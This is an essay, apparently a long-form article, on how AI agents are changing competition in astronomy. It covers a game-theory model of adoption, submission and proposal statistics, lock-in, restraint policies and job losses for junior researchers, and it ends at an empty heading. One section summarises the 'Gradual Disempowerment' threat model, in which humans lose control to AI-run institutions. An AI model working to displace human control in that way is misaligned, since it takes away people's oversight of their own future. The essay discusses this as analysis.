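An astronomer who adopts AI agents loses her lead once her rivals have them too. This matters because much of what astronomers want is a positional good, meaning its value depends on rank and one person's gain is another's loss. A department with one vacancy hires one astronomer, no matter how many papers the applicants have written. If two groups measure the mass of the same galaxy a month apart, the later result is a useful check, but most of the credit goes to the group that published first.

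Telescope time is the easiest of these goods to put figures on. In autumn 2026 astronomers asked for 138,460 hours on the James Webb Space Telescope. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs it, had 7,700 to offer, a ratio of 18 to 1 according to its *JWST Observer News*. The year before, the ratio was 13 to 1, with 2,639 general proposals, according to STScI's *Another Record Proposal Submission from JWST Observers* (2025). *STScI Announces the JWST Cycle 5 General Observer Program* (2026) lists 225 winning programmes, or about one for every twelve of those proposals.

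Grants and jobs depend on public money, and Sokol reports sharp cuts to science funding in the United States, along with threats to the visas of foreign students. Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals, told him that the situation for young scientists was "nightmarish".

Most of these prizes have some value beyond putting the winner ahead of rivals. An hour on the Webb telescope produces data whoever wins it, and a committee with many proposals to choose from may pick better science. But astronomers as a group cannot win more hours by writing better proposals, because the telescope's time is limited.

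### A contest with ten candidates

A small model shows how competition can push people to adopt a tool that does them no good as a group. Ten equally strong candidates compete for one permanent job, worth 100 to each of them. A candidate's chance of getting it is her share of the total effective effort. An AI agent triples her effective effort, but she gives up the equivalent of 5 to use it, counting the subscription, the hours spent learning it and any lost privacy or enjoyment.

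If nobody adopts the agent, each candidate has one chance in ten and can expect 100 × 1/10 = 10. If only one adopts, she supplies 3 of the 12 units of effort and can expect 100 × 3/12 − 5 = 20. If all but one adopt, the one who doesn't supplies 1 of the 28 units and can expect about 3.6. If all ten adopt, each supplies 3 of the 30 units and again has one chance in ten, but has paid for the agent and can expect 10 − 5 = 5.

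| Rivals who have adopted (of nine) | Abstain | Adopt at a cost of 5 | Adopt at a cost of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 17.00 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 11.67 | 8.67 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 8.64 | 5.64 |
| 6 | 4.55 | 7.50 | 4.50 |
| 9 | 3.57 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

At a cost of 5, a candidate does better by adopting no matter what her rivals do, so adoption is her dominant choice. But when all ten adopt, each ends up with half of what she could have expected if none had. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if all had chosen differently. Chwang's athletes face the same problem. A more powerful agent would not help, because even if it multiplied effort by thirty instead of three, each candidate would still have one chance in ten and would still bear the cost.

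The result depends on the cost. At a cost of 8, a candidate with five adopters among her rivals gains by adopting too, since she can expect 5.64 instead of 5. Once six have adopted, another candidate would get 4.50 by adopting and 4.55 by abstaining, so competition alone leads only six of the ten to adopt. Everybody is still worse off than at the start, including the four who do not adopt. With these numbers, all ten adopt if the cost is below about 6.4, and nobody does if it is above 15.

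The result also depends on how good the tool is and how much the prize is worth to the candidates. A tool that raised effort by 36%, the gain that Kusumegi and colleagues measured on arXiv, would add only about 3 to a lone adopter's expected prize, so nobody would adopt it at a cost of 5, but everybody would at a cost of 1. If the ten candidates already had tenure and were competing for a grant worth 20 to each, the original agent would raise a lone adopter's expected prize from 2 to 5, and this gain of 3 would not cover the cost of 5. The model therefore fits a job-seeker much better than it fits the professor in Princeton.

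Real candidates are not equal either, and AI helps some more than others. A candidate whose written English had held her back might gain a great deal. But if her rivals became three times as effective, she would have to become nearly five times as effective to end up better off than before.

The example so far assumes that the agent produces nothing of value except a change in rank. Suppose instead that universal adoption also yields knowledge that all candidates share, and that each values it at 8. Each then finishes with 5 + 8 = 13, which is better than the original 10, so there is no trap. Competition still pushes them to adopt, but they would have chosen this outcome together. The break-even value of the knowledge is 5, which is what each candidate otherwise loses when everyone adopts. Nobody can yet say whether the knowledge gained in astronomy is worth more or less than that, because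 the evidence is still so thin.

The candidates' calculations leave out external costs, which fall on people other than the decider. If each adopter did 50 worth of damage to strangers, the table would not change. The ten would together do 500 worth of damage while competing for a job worth 100, and each would still be right that adopting improved her chances.

### What has happened to papers and proposals

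If researchers are in a contest like this, their output should rise as the tools spread, while the prizes stay as scarce as before. Output has risen. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, reports that the site received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total took eight years to double, then nearly doubled again in two. Boboris names AI tools as one cause of the second increase.

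On 1 October arXiv began to limit how often anyone could submit. The astronomer Peter Coles, who blogs as telescoper (2026), says the limit is two papers a month and expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. arXiv still received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

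Those totals cover every subject on the site. Astrophysics grew more modestly, at least until the end of 2025. *Astrophysics Wrapped 2025* (Lewis, Shah and Alfred, 2026) counted 18,660 papers that year, up 14% from 16,333 in 2024. Theoretical particle physics has since grown faster. Woit (2026), in *HEP-TH and AI*, found that submissions in the summer of 2026 were about a third higher than in earlier years, and that August's were up 49%. He saw no sign that the papers were getting better, "rather the opposite". A physicist commenting on his post under the name Moshe was more hopeful, at least for people like himself who were "out of the rat race" and could use AI to improve their work rather than produce more of it. This is consistent with the model, because such researchers are no longer competing for a prize.

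Counts like these are easy to get wrong. In February, Woit reported that submissions in his field had nearly doubled. A reader pointed out that he had sorted papers by the date of their latest revision, which inflates the counts for recent months. The corrected figures in Woit's *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026) show a rise of about 13%. The Substack writer paulgp warns against the same mistake in economics, where annual growth rose only from 14% in 2022–2024 to 19% in 2024–2026.

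A rise in papers does not show why people wrote them, but Vishniac can see more than most because he knows who is submitting. He told Sokol that submissions to the society's journals had surged since language models became popular, and that reviewers had become harder to find. Much of the increase from established astronomers has since levelled off, but papers from outside the known community keep coming. In one case, a twenty-year-old working alone in Chennai wrote that a system he had built had conceived, carried out and written up a study of a distant radio source. By his account, one of the society's journals accepted the paper in March and later rejected it because he had not disclosed how he had used AI. In *New Guidelines on AI Use in AAS Journals*, Stickle explains that the journals are now introducing a compulsory disclosure statement for all submissions.

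The levelling off could mean that most established astronomers had already adopted the tools, since output jumps while people are adopting and then settles at a higher level. It could equally mean that they have run out of things worth publishing, or that the later, more capable agents have not changed how much they submit. The continuing growth from outsiders fits the model badly. A young man in Chennai with no academic post is probably not competing for a professorship. He has reason enough to submit a paper because he can now write one that looks professional.

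Journals more widely show a similar pattern. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) reports that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 rose 81% at journals that had been receiving fewer than 15 a quarter, and 20% at those receiving more than 1,500. If researchers were mainly competing for the most prestigious places, one might expect the big journals to grow fastest. But some of the gap is probably a statistical accident, because a small journal that received unusually few submissions in 2025 would tend to recover anyway.

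Proposals for telescope time are a cleaner test, since people write them only to compete for something scarce. The Webb telescope drew 1,931 proposals in 2023 and 2,377 in 2024, according to STScI's *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2024), then 2,935 in 2025 and 3,639 in 2026. If AI agents had set off a rush for telescope time as they spread in 2025 and 2026, growth should have sped up, but the yearly rates were 23%, 23% and 24%. The hours requested have risen faster than the number of proposals, so astronomers are also asking for more time in each one, which accounts for part of the jump to 18 to 1.

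Data from other observatories are no more conclusive. ALMA, an array of radio dishes in Chile, received a record 1,843 proposals in April 2026 (ESO, *Record Number of Proposals Submitted for ALMA Cycle 13*, 2026). That was 12% more than the 1,640 in the previous round (Hatsukade, *Current Metrics of EA Proposals*, 2026). The proposals requested more than 37,000 hours, and ALMA had planned to offer 4,300. Yet ALMA had received 1,838 proposals seven rounds earlier, long before ChatGPT (STScI, *JWST Observers Set World Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions*, 2023). At the European Southern Observatory's own telescopes, the time requested roughly doubled in the round that closed in September 2025, but ESO was allocating a full year of observing instead of the usual six months.

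The most direct evidence that competition drives the use of AI comes from business schools. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT, while their quality has fallen. The journal's editors wanted to know whether career incentives contributed. Many business schools care about a University of Texas at Dallas ranking that counts their professors' articles in 24 journals, and some schools had responded to it more strongly than others in the past. The Brighter Side News' *AI is flooding peer review* reports that the schools with the strongest response increased their submissions after ChatGPT appeared, mostly with papers that a detector scored as more than 15% AI-written. A general improvement in writing tools would not explain why the growth was concentrated in those schools.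 Hiring committees in astronomy also count papers, although the field has no comparable list of journals.

Together, the figures support the claim that researchers produce more when AI makes it easy, and in one field they link the increase to competition. They don't show how much of the growth in astronomy comes from people who fear falling behind.

### The arms race and the price of leaving it

Roberto Trotta, a cosmologist at Imperial College London and the Italian research school SISSA, thinks the fear is widespread. Less than two weeks after Kipping's podcast, he wrote in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) that students, scientists and institutions "might all feel trapped in an AI arms race". Over a drink at a conference, an enthusiastic colleague from a leading institution had told him that work that used to take three months now took a day.

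Trotta does not doubt that agents are fast, and he expects astronomers to need AI to handle the large amounts of data from new telescopes, but he objects to handing over the reasoning. He says academia exists to advance knowledge *for humans*, and that scientists who outsource their thinking to agents will become less able to judge what the agents produce. Competition may also lead universities to replace doctoral posts with much cheaper credits for running agents on a company's servers.

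Scientific publishing, in Trotta's description, already looks something like an arms race. Authors produce more papers than volunteer reviewers can read. One AI conference received 31,000 submissions and is therefore trying AI-assisted review. Trotta quotes the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan, who expects that agents will eventually write all the papers and other agents will read and summarise them for people. Authors and reviewers would then be far more productive, but nobody would necessarily understand more.

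Trotta's phrase "might all feel trapped" is cautious, and he offers no survey to support it. He also treats the race as a reason for restraint and calls for a debate between scientists and humanists. But restraint works only if enough people practise it. In the model, a lone candidate who followed his advice would reduce her prospects from 5 to 3.6 and barely slow the others.

A researcher who has adopted an agent would also lose more by stopping than she would have lost by never starting. When nobody had the agent, a candidate without it could expect 10. Adoption creates lock-in by changing the alternatives, so people keep paying for a tool they might have been happier without. Hiring committees add to this lock-in as they get used to higher output. An applicant with ten papers looks weaker once her rivals have fifteen, even if her papers are just as good as before.

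Lock-in gives a seller room to raise the price. When all ten candidates use the agent, one who abandons it sees her expected prize fall from 10 to about 3.6, a loss of 6.4. A company that received the whole private cost could therefore charge each candidate almost 6.4, collecting about 64 from ten people competing for a job worth 100. If the agent produced no shared knowledge, the candidates as a group would have gained nothing from it. The hours they had already spent learning to use it would not limit the price, because cancelling would not recover them. If the original private cost of 5 consisted of 3 for the effort of learning and 2 for the subscription, the subscription price could more than triple before any candidate did better by cancelling.

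Scientists have noticed the danger of dependence, which came up over lunch in Princeton. In Cecilia Garraffo's office, the group Sokol listened to asked whether AI would open science to more people or make it dependent on some of the world's richest corporations. Universities can become dependent too. The physicist Emil Martinec, commenting on Woit's post, wrote that he had started working with Claude when his university bought a licence for everyone. Such a licence removes most of the cost to the individual, which makes adoption more likely, but the university faces any later price increase.

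Competition between sellers limits how much they can charge. The professor at the Institute had GPT as a backup, so he could have switched if Anthropic had tried to charge him far more than OpenAI. But lower prices don't help an astronomer who wants to work without an agent.

A loss of faith in paper counts could loosen the lock-in. Natalie Hogg, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, wrote in a blog post quoted by Sokol that language models are forcing astronomers to admit how poorly they assess themselves and their peers. If anyone can produce a respectable-looking paper in an afternoon, a long list of papers stops being evidence of talent, and committees have a reason to look at something else. They might read the papers, or they might fall back on reputation and famous institutions, which would help professors more than graduate students. Vishniac fears something similar at the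 journals, where he thinks a flood of poor papers would leave editors little choice but "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping".

### The same pressure on whole institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, extends this reasoning to companies, governments and culture. Its central claim is that people could lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its operators wanted. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast.

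The argument begins with employers, who fall behind if they keep people in jobs that machines do better and more cheaply. Duvenaud imagines a hospital where letting a human operate looks as reckless as letting a child do it. The hospital would stop using human surgeons even if everyone there were fond of them. Investors then see less reason to pay for universities and training, because educated people no longer bring the best return.

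The next stage is political. Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries largely because they needed them, especially as workers, and because freedom and property rights proved the best way to achieve growth. A state that no longer needed its citizens' work would lose that reason to educate them or share power with them, and a state that continued to do so might fall behind its rivals. No stage of this process requires anyone to want people to lose their place.

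Duvenaud accepts in part economists' standard objection to the first step. They argue that even if machines are better at everything, it makes economic sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave other work to people, so people should always be able to find work at some wage. He answers that employing people may not be worth the trouble, even at a low wage. For example, he thinks the law is only one of the reasons companies do not hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour.

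The main reply is that people, helped by AI that really serves them, can see such an outcome coming and agree to prevent it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that it will be enough. People cannot always coordinate against a disaster they see coming, as happened before the First World War. Governments also may not let citizens have AI that helps them organise against the government. He says it is unclear which force will prove stronger.

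The reply looks stronger for astronomy than for the economy as a whole. A company that refuses to replace its staff can go bankrupt, but a department that publishes less than its rivals survives as long as somebody pays for it. Most of that money comes from governments, universities and foundations, which can choose to fund the training of people even if that produces fewer papers. Astronomers also sit on many of the committees that award jobs and telescope time. As a group, they have more control than most workers over the terms on which they compete, although an individual applicant has to accept those terms.

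## Whether adoption is unavoidable

Astronomers who sit on hiring and telescope committees could shape how their colleagues use AI agents, unless adoption will go ahead whatever they do. People who call adoption inevitable may mean that astronomers will in fact adopt agents, that each astronomer has a strong reason to, or that no group of astronomers could decide otherwise. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first two can be true when the third is false. For example, everyone in a town may drive to work, each for a good reason, even though the town could have built a tramway.

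Offner (2026), in *AI Reaches for the Stars*, forecasts that AI will become a "copilot" at every stage of astronomical research. She calls this future "clear", although she thinks the profession as a whole is still some way from embracing it. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) argues that an individual scholar of culture will probably need some automation "to stay competitive in academia". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) comes closest to denying that anyone has a choice. It argues that nobody acting alone can set the pace, because anyone who can use the models can use agents. But a whole profession might be able to, and the same paper urges scientists to stop counting papers and judge results by their correctness and usefulness, which would be pointless advice if institutions could change nothing.

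### How a forecast can help to come true

An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the outcome was unavoidable, because the forecast may have helped cause it. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts about a new tool can have a similar effect. Suppose that in a department of 100 astronomers, 20 will adopt agents whatever happens, 20 never will, and the other 60 will adopt only if they expect more than half of the department to do so. A forecast of 20% adoption would lead those 60 to hold back and a forecast of 80% would lead them to adopt, so either forecast would come true.

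Rivalry alone does not explain why the 60 would wait for the others, since a candidate competing for a single job gains most from an agent when nobody else has one. Those who expect everyone to use agents also make decisions that each make it a little harder to work without one. A committee will look for longer lists of papers, a student may not bother learning to program, and a university may buy a licence for all its staff.

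### How many scientists use AI, and for what

In 2024 the American Astronomical Society surveyed nearly 500 astronomers. Offner reports that 48% had used AI to program and 33% as a writing assistant. These figures are out of date because they predate the common use of agents.

Italy's National Institute for Astrophysics has since surveyed its own staff, using a questionnaire designed in spring 2025. *GenAI at INAF* (Cabras, 2026) reports 371 responses from about a fifth of the workforce, including technicians and administrators. About half of the respondents used AI every week or every day, and doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers used it most. About 46% used it to develop software and 39% for academic writing, mostly to check or polish their language. Only about 9% had it draft text from scratch. People interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the true rates may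 have been lower at the time.

Nearly a fifth of the Italian respondents paid for AI tools themselves, which Cabras attributes to a wish to stay competitive. Some may just have wanted a better tool, as one respondent said the free models could not handle complex reasoning.

Surveys of scientists in general show rapid growth in AI use. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a worldwide survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% the year before. Only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work, which suggests that many people adopt it for other reasons. The news digest *AI is saving time and money in research* summarises a survey by the publisher Wiley, in which 62% used AI for research or publication, up from 45% in 2024. In that survey, 73% said AI had improved the quality of their work. By September 2026, about half of the British and American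 scientists in the survey by Google and its partners were using AI every day.

None of these figures measures agent use. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a paragraph or find a paper is using AI, but has not delegated a multi-step task. The best evidence of how much this distinction matters is Anthropic's early 2026 survey of social scientists, in which 81% of respondents had used generative AI in their research but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Astronomers write more code than most social scientists, so their rate is probably higher, and agents have improved since the survey. About a third of the people in the room at Princeton had given agents control of their files and email, but the people there were a small and unusual group.

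The forecast that nearly all astronomers will use AI for something has almost come true. Whether nearly all will adopt agents is still an open question, and the forecasters who predict it are extrapolating.

### Two extreme policies and a middle way

David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, describes two extreme policies the profession could adopt in response and argues against both. Under one, which he calls "let-them-cook", astronomers would encourage language models to conceive, carry out and write up projects, and would themselves mostly read, check and discuss the results. Hogg concedes that this would produce new knowledge and give the public much of what it enjoys about astronomy.

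His main practical objection is that people could not keep up with the models' output. He compares the minutes a model needs for a project with the months a capable team needs, and gets a ratio of about 100,000. He then estimates that the computers American astronomers already control could run around 10,000 copies of a model at once. Multiplying the two gives a billion times the output of one person. Astronomers have a duty to check and cite work that bears on their own, and they would be unable to do so at that volume.

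Hogg invites readers to find the flaw in this argument and suggests one himself, that the world does not produce a billion good project ideas a year. He replies that if ideas were scarce, the models would still use up most of them. The figure of a billion is hard to take literally, since projects need data and somebody has to pay for the computing, but the argument holds with much smaller numbers. The 18,660 astrophysics papers of 2025 amount to about 50 a day. A hundredfold increase would mean about 5,000 a day, which nobody could follow without leaving most of the reading to machines.

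He would object even if the papers came slowly. People become astrophysicists by doing astrophysics, so a profession that handed over the work would eventually have no astrophysicists. He also worries about reproducibility, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time and companies keep replacing the models.

The opposite policy is "ban-and-punish", under which astronomers could use language models only for menial tasks such as summarising documentation, and would face penalties for anything more. Research would go on much as it did in 2019, except that someone would have to enforce the ban. As the models improve, their output becomes harder to tell from a person's, so Hogg expects a contest between detection and evasion like the one over student essays. A ban would also violate academic freedom, which he thinks students and postdoctoral researchers deserve as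 much as professors do.

Hogg thinks there must be a middle way, but he is not sure he can find it or how astronomers could agree on it if he did. Some of his colleagues have made suggestions. In *Large language models are not the problem*, the Cambridge astrophysicist Hiranya Peiris (2026) argues that astronomers who fear a machine could replicate their contribution should be doing something better. That may be good advice for an established researcher, but a beginner's work is often the kind a machine can replicate.

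A. R. Rao of the Tata Institute in Mumbai would have AI write papers so that people could return to discovery. He admits that *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* rests on two rather extreme assumptions, including that AI cannot do original astrophysics. That was already doubtful when he wrote it in September 2026. Models had by then produced a proof for Strominger and a theorem under Schwartz's supervision, and it is hard to see why they could do original work in physics but not in astrophysics.

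The cosmologist Natalie Hogg (2026) argues in *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, a comment for *Nature Astronomy*, that agents remove the human interpretation of scientific results, and predicts that their use will lead to substantial distrust of the literature. One reason to agree with her is that only someone who could have interpreted the results themselves can vouch for an agent's interpretation.

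This reasoning is weakest where a result is much easier to check than to produce, as with Kipping's integral, but interpretations are seldom much easier to check than to make. To judge whether a faint signal comes from a planet or a spot on the star, an astronomer has to think through most of the alternatives, which is much of the work of interpreting it. The warning about distrust is also persuasive, because a reader cannot tell from a polished paper whether anybody understood it.

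These proposals conflict, which supports David Hogg's doubt that the whole profession could agree. But the profession need not act as one body, because each research group can set its own policy. Eight people who meet every week can agree on a rule and notice when somebody ignores it. A white paper on setting such policies, *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026), came out of a workshop that the Space Telescope Science Institute organised with the European Space Agency and the Astrophysics Data System, a library of astronomical papers.

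### Two earlier cases of restraint

Biologists have held back as a profession. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared some of the resulting bacteria might be dangerous. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the following year and could withdraw funding from those who broke them.

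The agreement held partly because the pause was short and covered specific experiments, few laboratories had the necessary skills, and the NIH paid for much of the American research. It held less well where competition was fierce. In 1977 a San Francisco group racing to clone the gene for insulin used a ring of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The group later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified ring.

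The feared dangers of recombinant DNA did not appear, the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years, and the technique spread throughout biology. The Asilomar conference is therefore evidence that scientists can choose when and under what conditions to adopt a useful technology, but not that they can refuse it permanently.

Limits on heritable genome editing come closer to a refusal. This editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to use the technique to create children until it was safe and had broad public support, and many countries ban it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The limits have since come under commercial pressure.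 In 2025 American start-ups raised money for research on editing embryos.

Someone who breaks the rules in this field needs a clinic, embryos and willing parents, and can expect disgrace if they publish. Most scientists have no reason to try. An astronomer needs only a laptop and a subscription to use an agent, leaves little trace, and may benefit every day. A lasting ban on agents would therefore be far harder to maintain than either of the biologists' agreements. Conditions on their use are more realistic, especially where astronomers have to submit their work to someone else.

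### Rules that change the rewards

A limit on how much people submit is much easier to enforce than a rule about how they produced it, because officials only have to count. In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. One investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency also said it would refuse applications that AI had substantially written, but enforcing that rule requires someone to detect the AI writing.

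The cap took effect that September. According to the NIH, few investigators had been submitting more than six applications a year, so the cap cannot have reduced the total much. It is useful because it removes the reward for using an agent to write a seventh, but applicants still have good reason to use agents to improve the six they are allowed. Most American astronomers apply to NASA and the National Science Foundation instead, so the cap has little direct effect on them.

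The preprint site arXiv has tried restricting both the types of paper it accepts and the number each author can submit. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review, because language models had made them so easy to write. In October 2026 arXiv limited authors across the site to two papers a month. That still allows 24 a year, far more than most astronomers write, and arXiv received a record number of papers in the limit's first month. Submissions might have been even higher without the limit, but it can only restrain very prolific authors and doesn't prevent growth from many people each writing one more paper.

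Disclosure rules let people use AI but require them to say so. *ACORN* (2026), which proposes standards for reporting how researchers use agents, notes that all five of the largest academic publishers require disclosure. Together they have more than 10,000 journals and published over 2.2 million articles in 2025. Readers have good reason to want this information, because an agent can quickly run many analyses and a researcher can then report the one that looks best. Yet researchers often don't report using AI, and those who do disclose it in different ways.

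The penalty for not disclosing AI use can be severe. The young man in Chennai says he lost an accepted paper over it. Such a case may lead other authors to disclose their use, but it could also lead them to hide it more carefully, particularly if they suspect that editors think less of papers that mention AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* therefore urges scientists not to penalise disclosure. That would make disclosure safer, but disclosure alone would then do little to reduce the advantage of using an agent.

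Observatories can set conditions in their calls for proposals, and the Hubble Space Telescope's latest call includes guidelines on generative AI. A rule at ALMA, the array of radio dishes in Chile, may be more effective. For most proposals, a member of the submitting team has to review ten others, a requirement ALMA introduced before ChatGPT existed. An agent may cut the work of writing a proposal to an afternoon, but someone on the team still has to do ten reviews for each one submitted.

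That deterrent weakens if agents write the reviews as well. According to Sokol, many astronomers already have agents do a first reading of their peers' proposals. ALMA still received a record number of proposals in 2026, though barely more than in 2018. We can't tell from those totals how many more there would have been without the rule.

There is little evidence on any of these measures, mainly because most are new. None has yet been shown to slow the adoption of agents, and most aim only to limit the damage. But they do show that institutions can change the rewards without first getting every astronomer to agree.

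### The same reasoning among AI developers

The companies that build the agents describe a similar trap. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had once dismissed a pause as impossible because foreign rivals would carry on and trillions of dollars of capital weighed against it.

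In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The delay was to last at least six weeks, until January, while the company improved its security and its methods for making the model behave as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the decision and that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

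Anthropic's decision is evidence that competition leaves some room for restraint. It is weaker evidence that restraint can last, since six weeks is short and the company could withstand the delay. Anthropic has said that a wider pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could show credibly that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the company's call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The later delay is some evidence against that view.

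Developers who try to coordinate also face a legal obstacle. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Such agreements are the usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma. The plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

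Astronomers are in an easier position because a journal or an observatory can set the same conditions for everyone who applies to it, so rival departments do not need to make a pact. There is only one Webb telescope, for example, so anyone who wants to use it must follow its rules on proposals.

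## What job displacement means for students and junior researchers

The professor at the Institute acknowledged that AI threatens jobs, and in astronomy the most exposed jobs are those of students and postdoctoral researchers. A department might fund fewer posts, or it might keep the posts but train people less well because students hand the hard parts of a project to an agent. Fewer people might also want to enter the field, because they expect machines to do the work they had looked forward to. These harms can occur separately, so a department could have as many students as before and still produce fewer people who can do astronomy.

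Established professors decide how many students to take and what work to give them. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* points out that tenure protects these professors from the consequences. They also get more out of AI tools. Rafael Martínez-Galarza of AstroAI told Sokol that he was in a "sweet spot" because he had learned to program and supervise before AI arrived. He had avoided saying in front of students that prompts could replace many of his discussions with them.

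Some of the loss may never appear in hiring figures. Kipping now publishes papers by himself, which is unusual in his field, and expects small collaborations to become rarer. Scientists used to invite a co-author to do a particular calculation that a model can now do in minutes. Junior researchers often got their first outside collaborations that way.

### A student or a subscription

The retelling of Kipping's podcast says a doctoral student costs about $100,000 a year, including salary, health insurance and tuition, and a model costs $20 a month. On those figures, a student costs about 400 times as much. The essay adds that a model can finish a first-year project in an evening, while a student takes twelve months.

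The $20 figure is too low for serious use, but the agent is still much cheaper at higher estimates. The professor himself was spending hundreds of dollars a month, and at $300 a month the ratio falls to about 28. *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a survey of young mathematicians in which one respondent made a similar comparison between $40,000 a year for a postdoc and $2,000 of AI computing for a professor, a ratio of 20.

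But using an agent takes a professor's time as well as a subscription fee. Matthew Schwartz spent more than fifty hours supervising Claude on one paper, about as long as he would spend meeting a student for an hour a week for a year. The agent saved him months of waiting but little or no supervision time. At that rate, a professor with 200 hours a year to spare could produce four papers with agents. To produce more, the professor would need others to supervise agents, such as a postdoc or an experienced student. Beginners can't do that yet, so their posts are the easiest to cut. Better models will need less supervision, which will weaken the case for funding experienced students too.

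The comparison also covers only the papers a student produces. A university spends the $100,000 partly to train the student as a scientist, which a subscription doesn't do. A department also couldn't always make the switch, because a fellowship awarded to a student can't normally be spent on software.

In September 2025, a guest speaker ran Denario at New York University and told an audience of mostly graduate students that with tools like this, "you no longer need grad students". He asked why anyone would wait months for a young scientist to finish a project when an AI could give the answer within an hour. Matthew Daunt, then in the later years of his doctorate, told Sokol that the comment "kind of pissed me off". David Hogg, who met with Daunt straight afterwards, remembers him saying, "I'm not cattle."

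Daunt's doubts about whether Denario's papers are useful become less reassuring as models improve, but his remark about cattle does not depend on how good the papers are. That remark prompted Hogg to write his paper on why people do astrophysics, in which he argues that students are part of the purpose of the work.

Schwartz's comparison of Claude to a second-year graduate student caused similar offence. A physics student at the Center for Astrophysics told Sokol that it implied everyone in the office was obsolete until their third year, but doubted that they were so easy to replace. Even if the comparison is accurate, departments still have to admit first-year students to have third-year students later.

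### Admissions and money

American universities are admitting fewer doctoral students, but the main causes so far appear to be money and immigration policy. New doctoral enrolment in the sciences fell by 10% in 2025, according to MATR's *As Universities Cut Back Research New Ph.D. Enrollment in the Sciences Dropped* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* story. International students accounted for most of the fall. For autumn 2026, leading research universities cut admissions by a further 15%. University leaders blamed uncertain federal research funding, according to 星島日報's *研究型大學減招博士生 恐危及新一代人才培育* (2026).

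The National Science Foundation (NSF) has sharply reduced the number of astronomy grants it awards, with a smaller drop in physics (Zhang, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, 2026). It also expects to award far fewer graduate fellowships in 2027 (Zhang, *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*, 2026). NASA has alarmed researchers by subjecting grants it had already approved to extra reviews and delays (Zhang, *NASA Funding Delays Raise Alarms for Researchers*, 2026).

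None of the admissions figures is specific to astronomy or physics, and none counts postdoctoral posts. *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications* (LaChance, 2026) quotes data showing that applications from American students rose by 3% while those from abroad fell by 21%. This hints that AI was not putting people off research, since one would expect Americans to lose interest too. But most of those students applied around the end of 2025, before the largest advances in AI mathematics and before many departments had begun to argue about agents. Students applying now, for autumn 2027, know much more about what agents can do.

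AI could still make a temporary cut in student positions permanent. A professor who loses a grant and cannot replace a student may learn to manage with an AI agent, and may decide he no longer needs a student even if the money returns two years later. There is no evidence yet that this has happened, and admissions figures collected during a funding crisis could not show it.

### What young mathematicians expect

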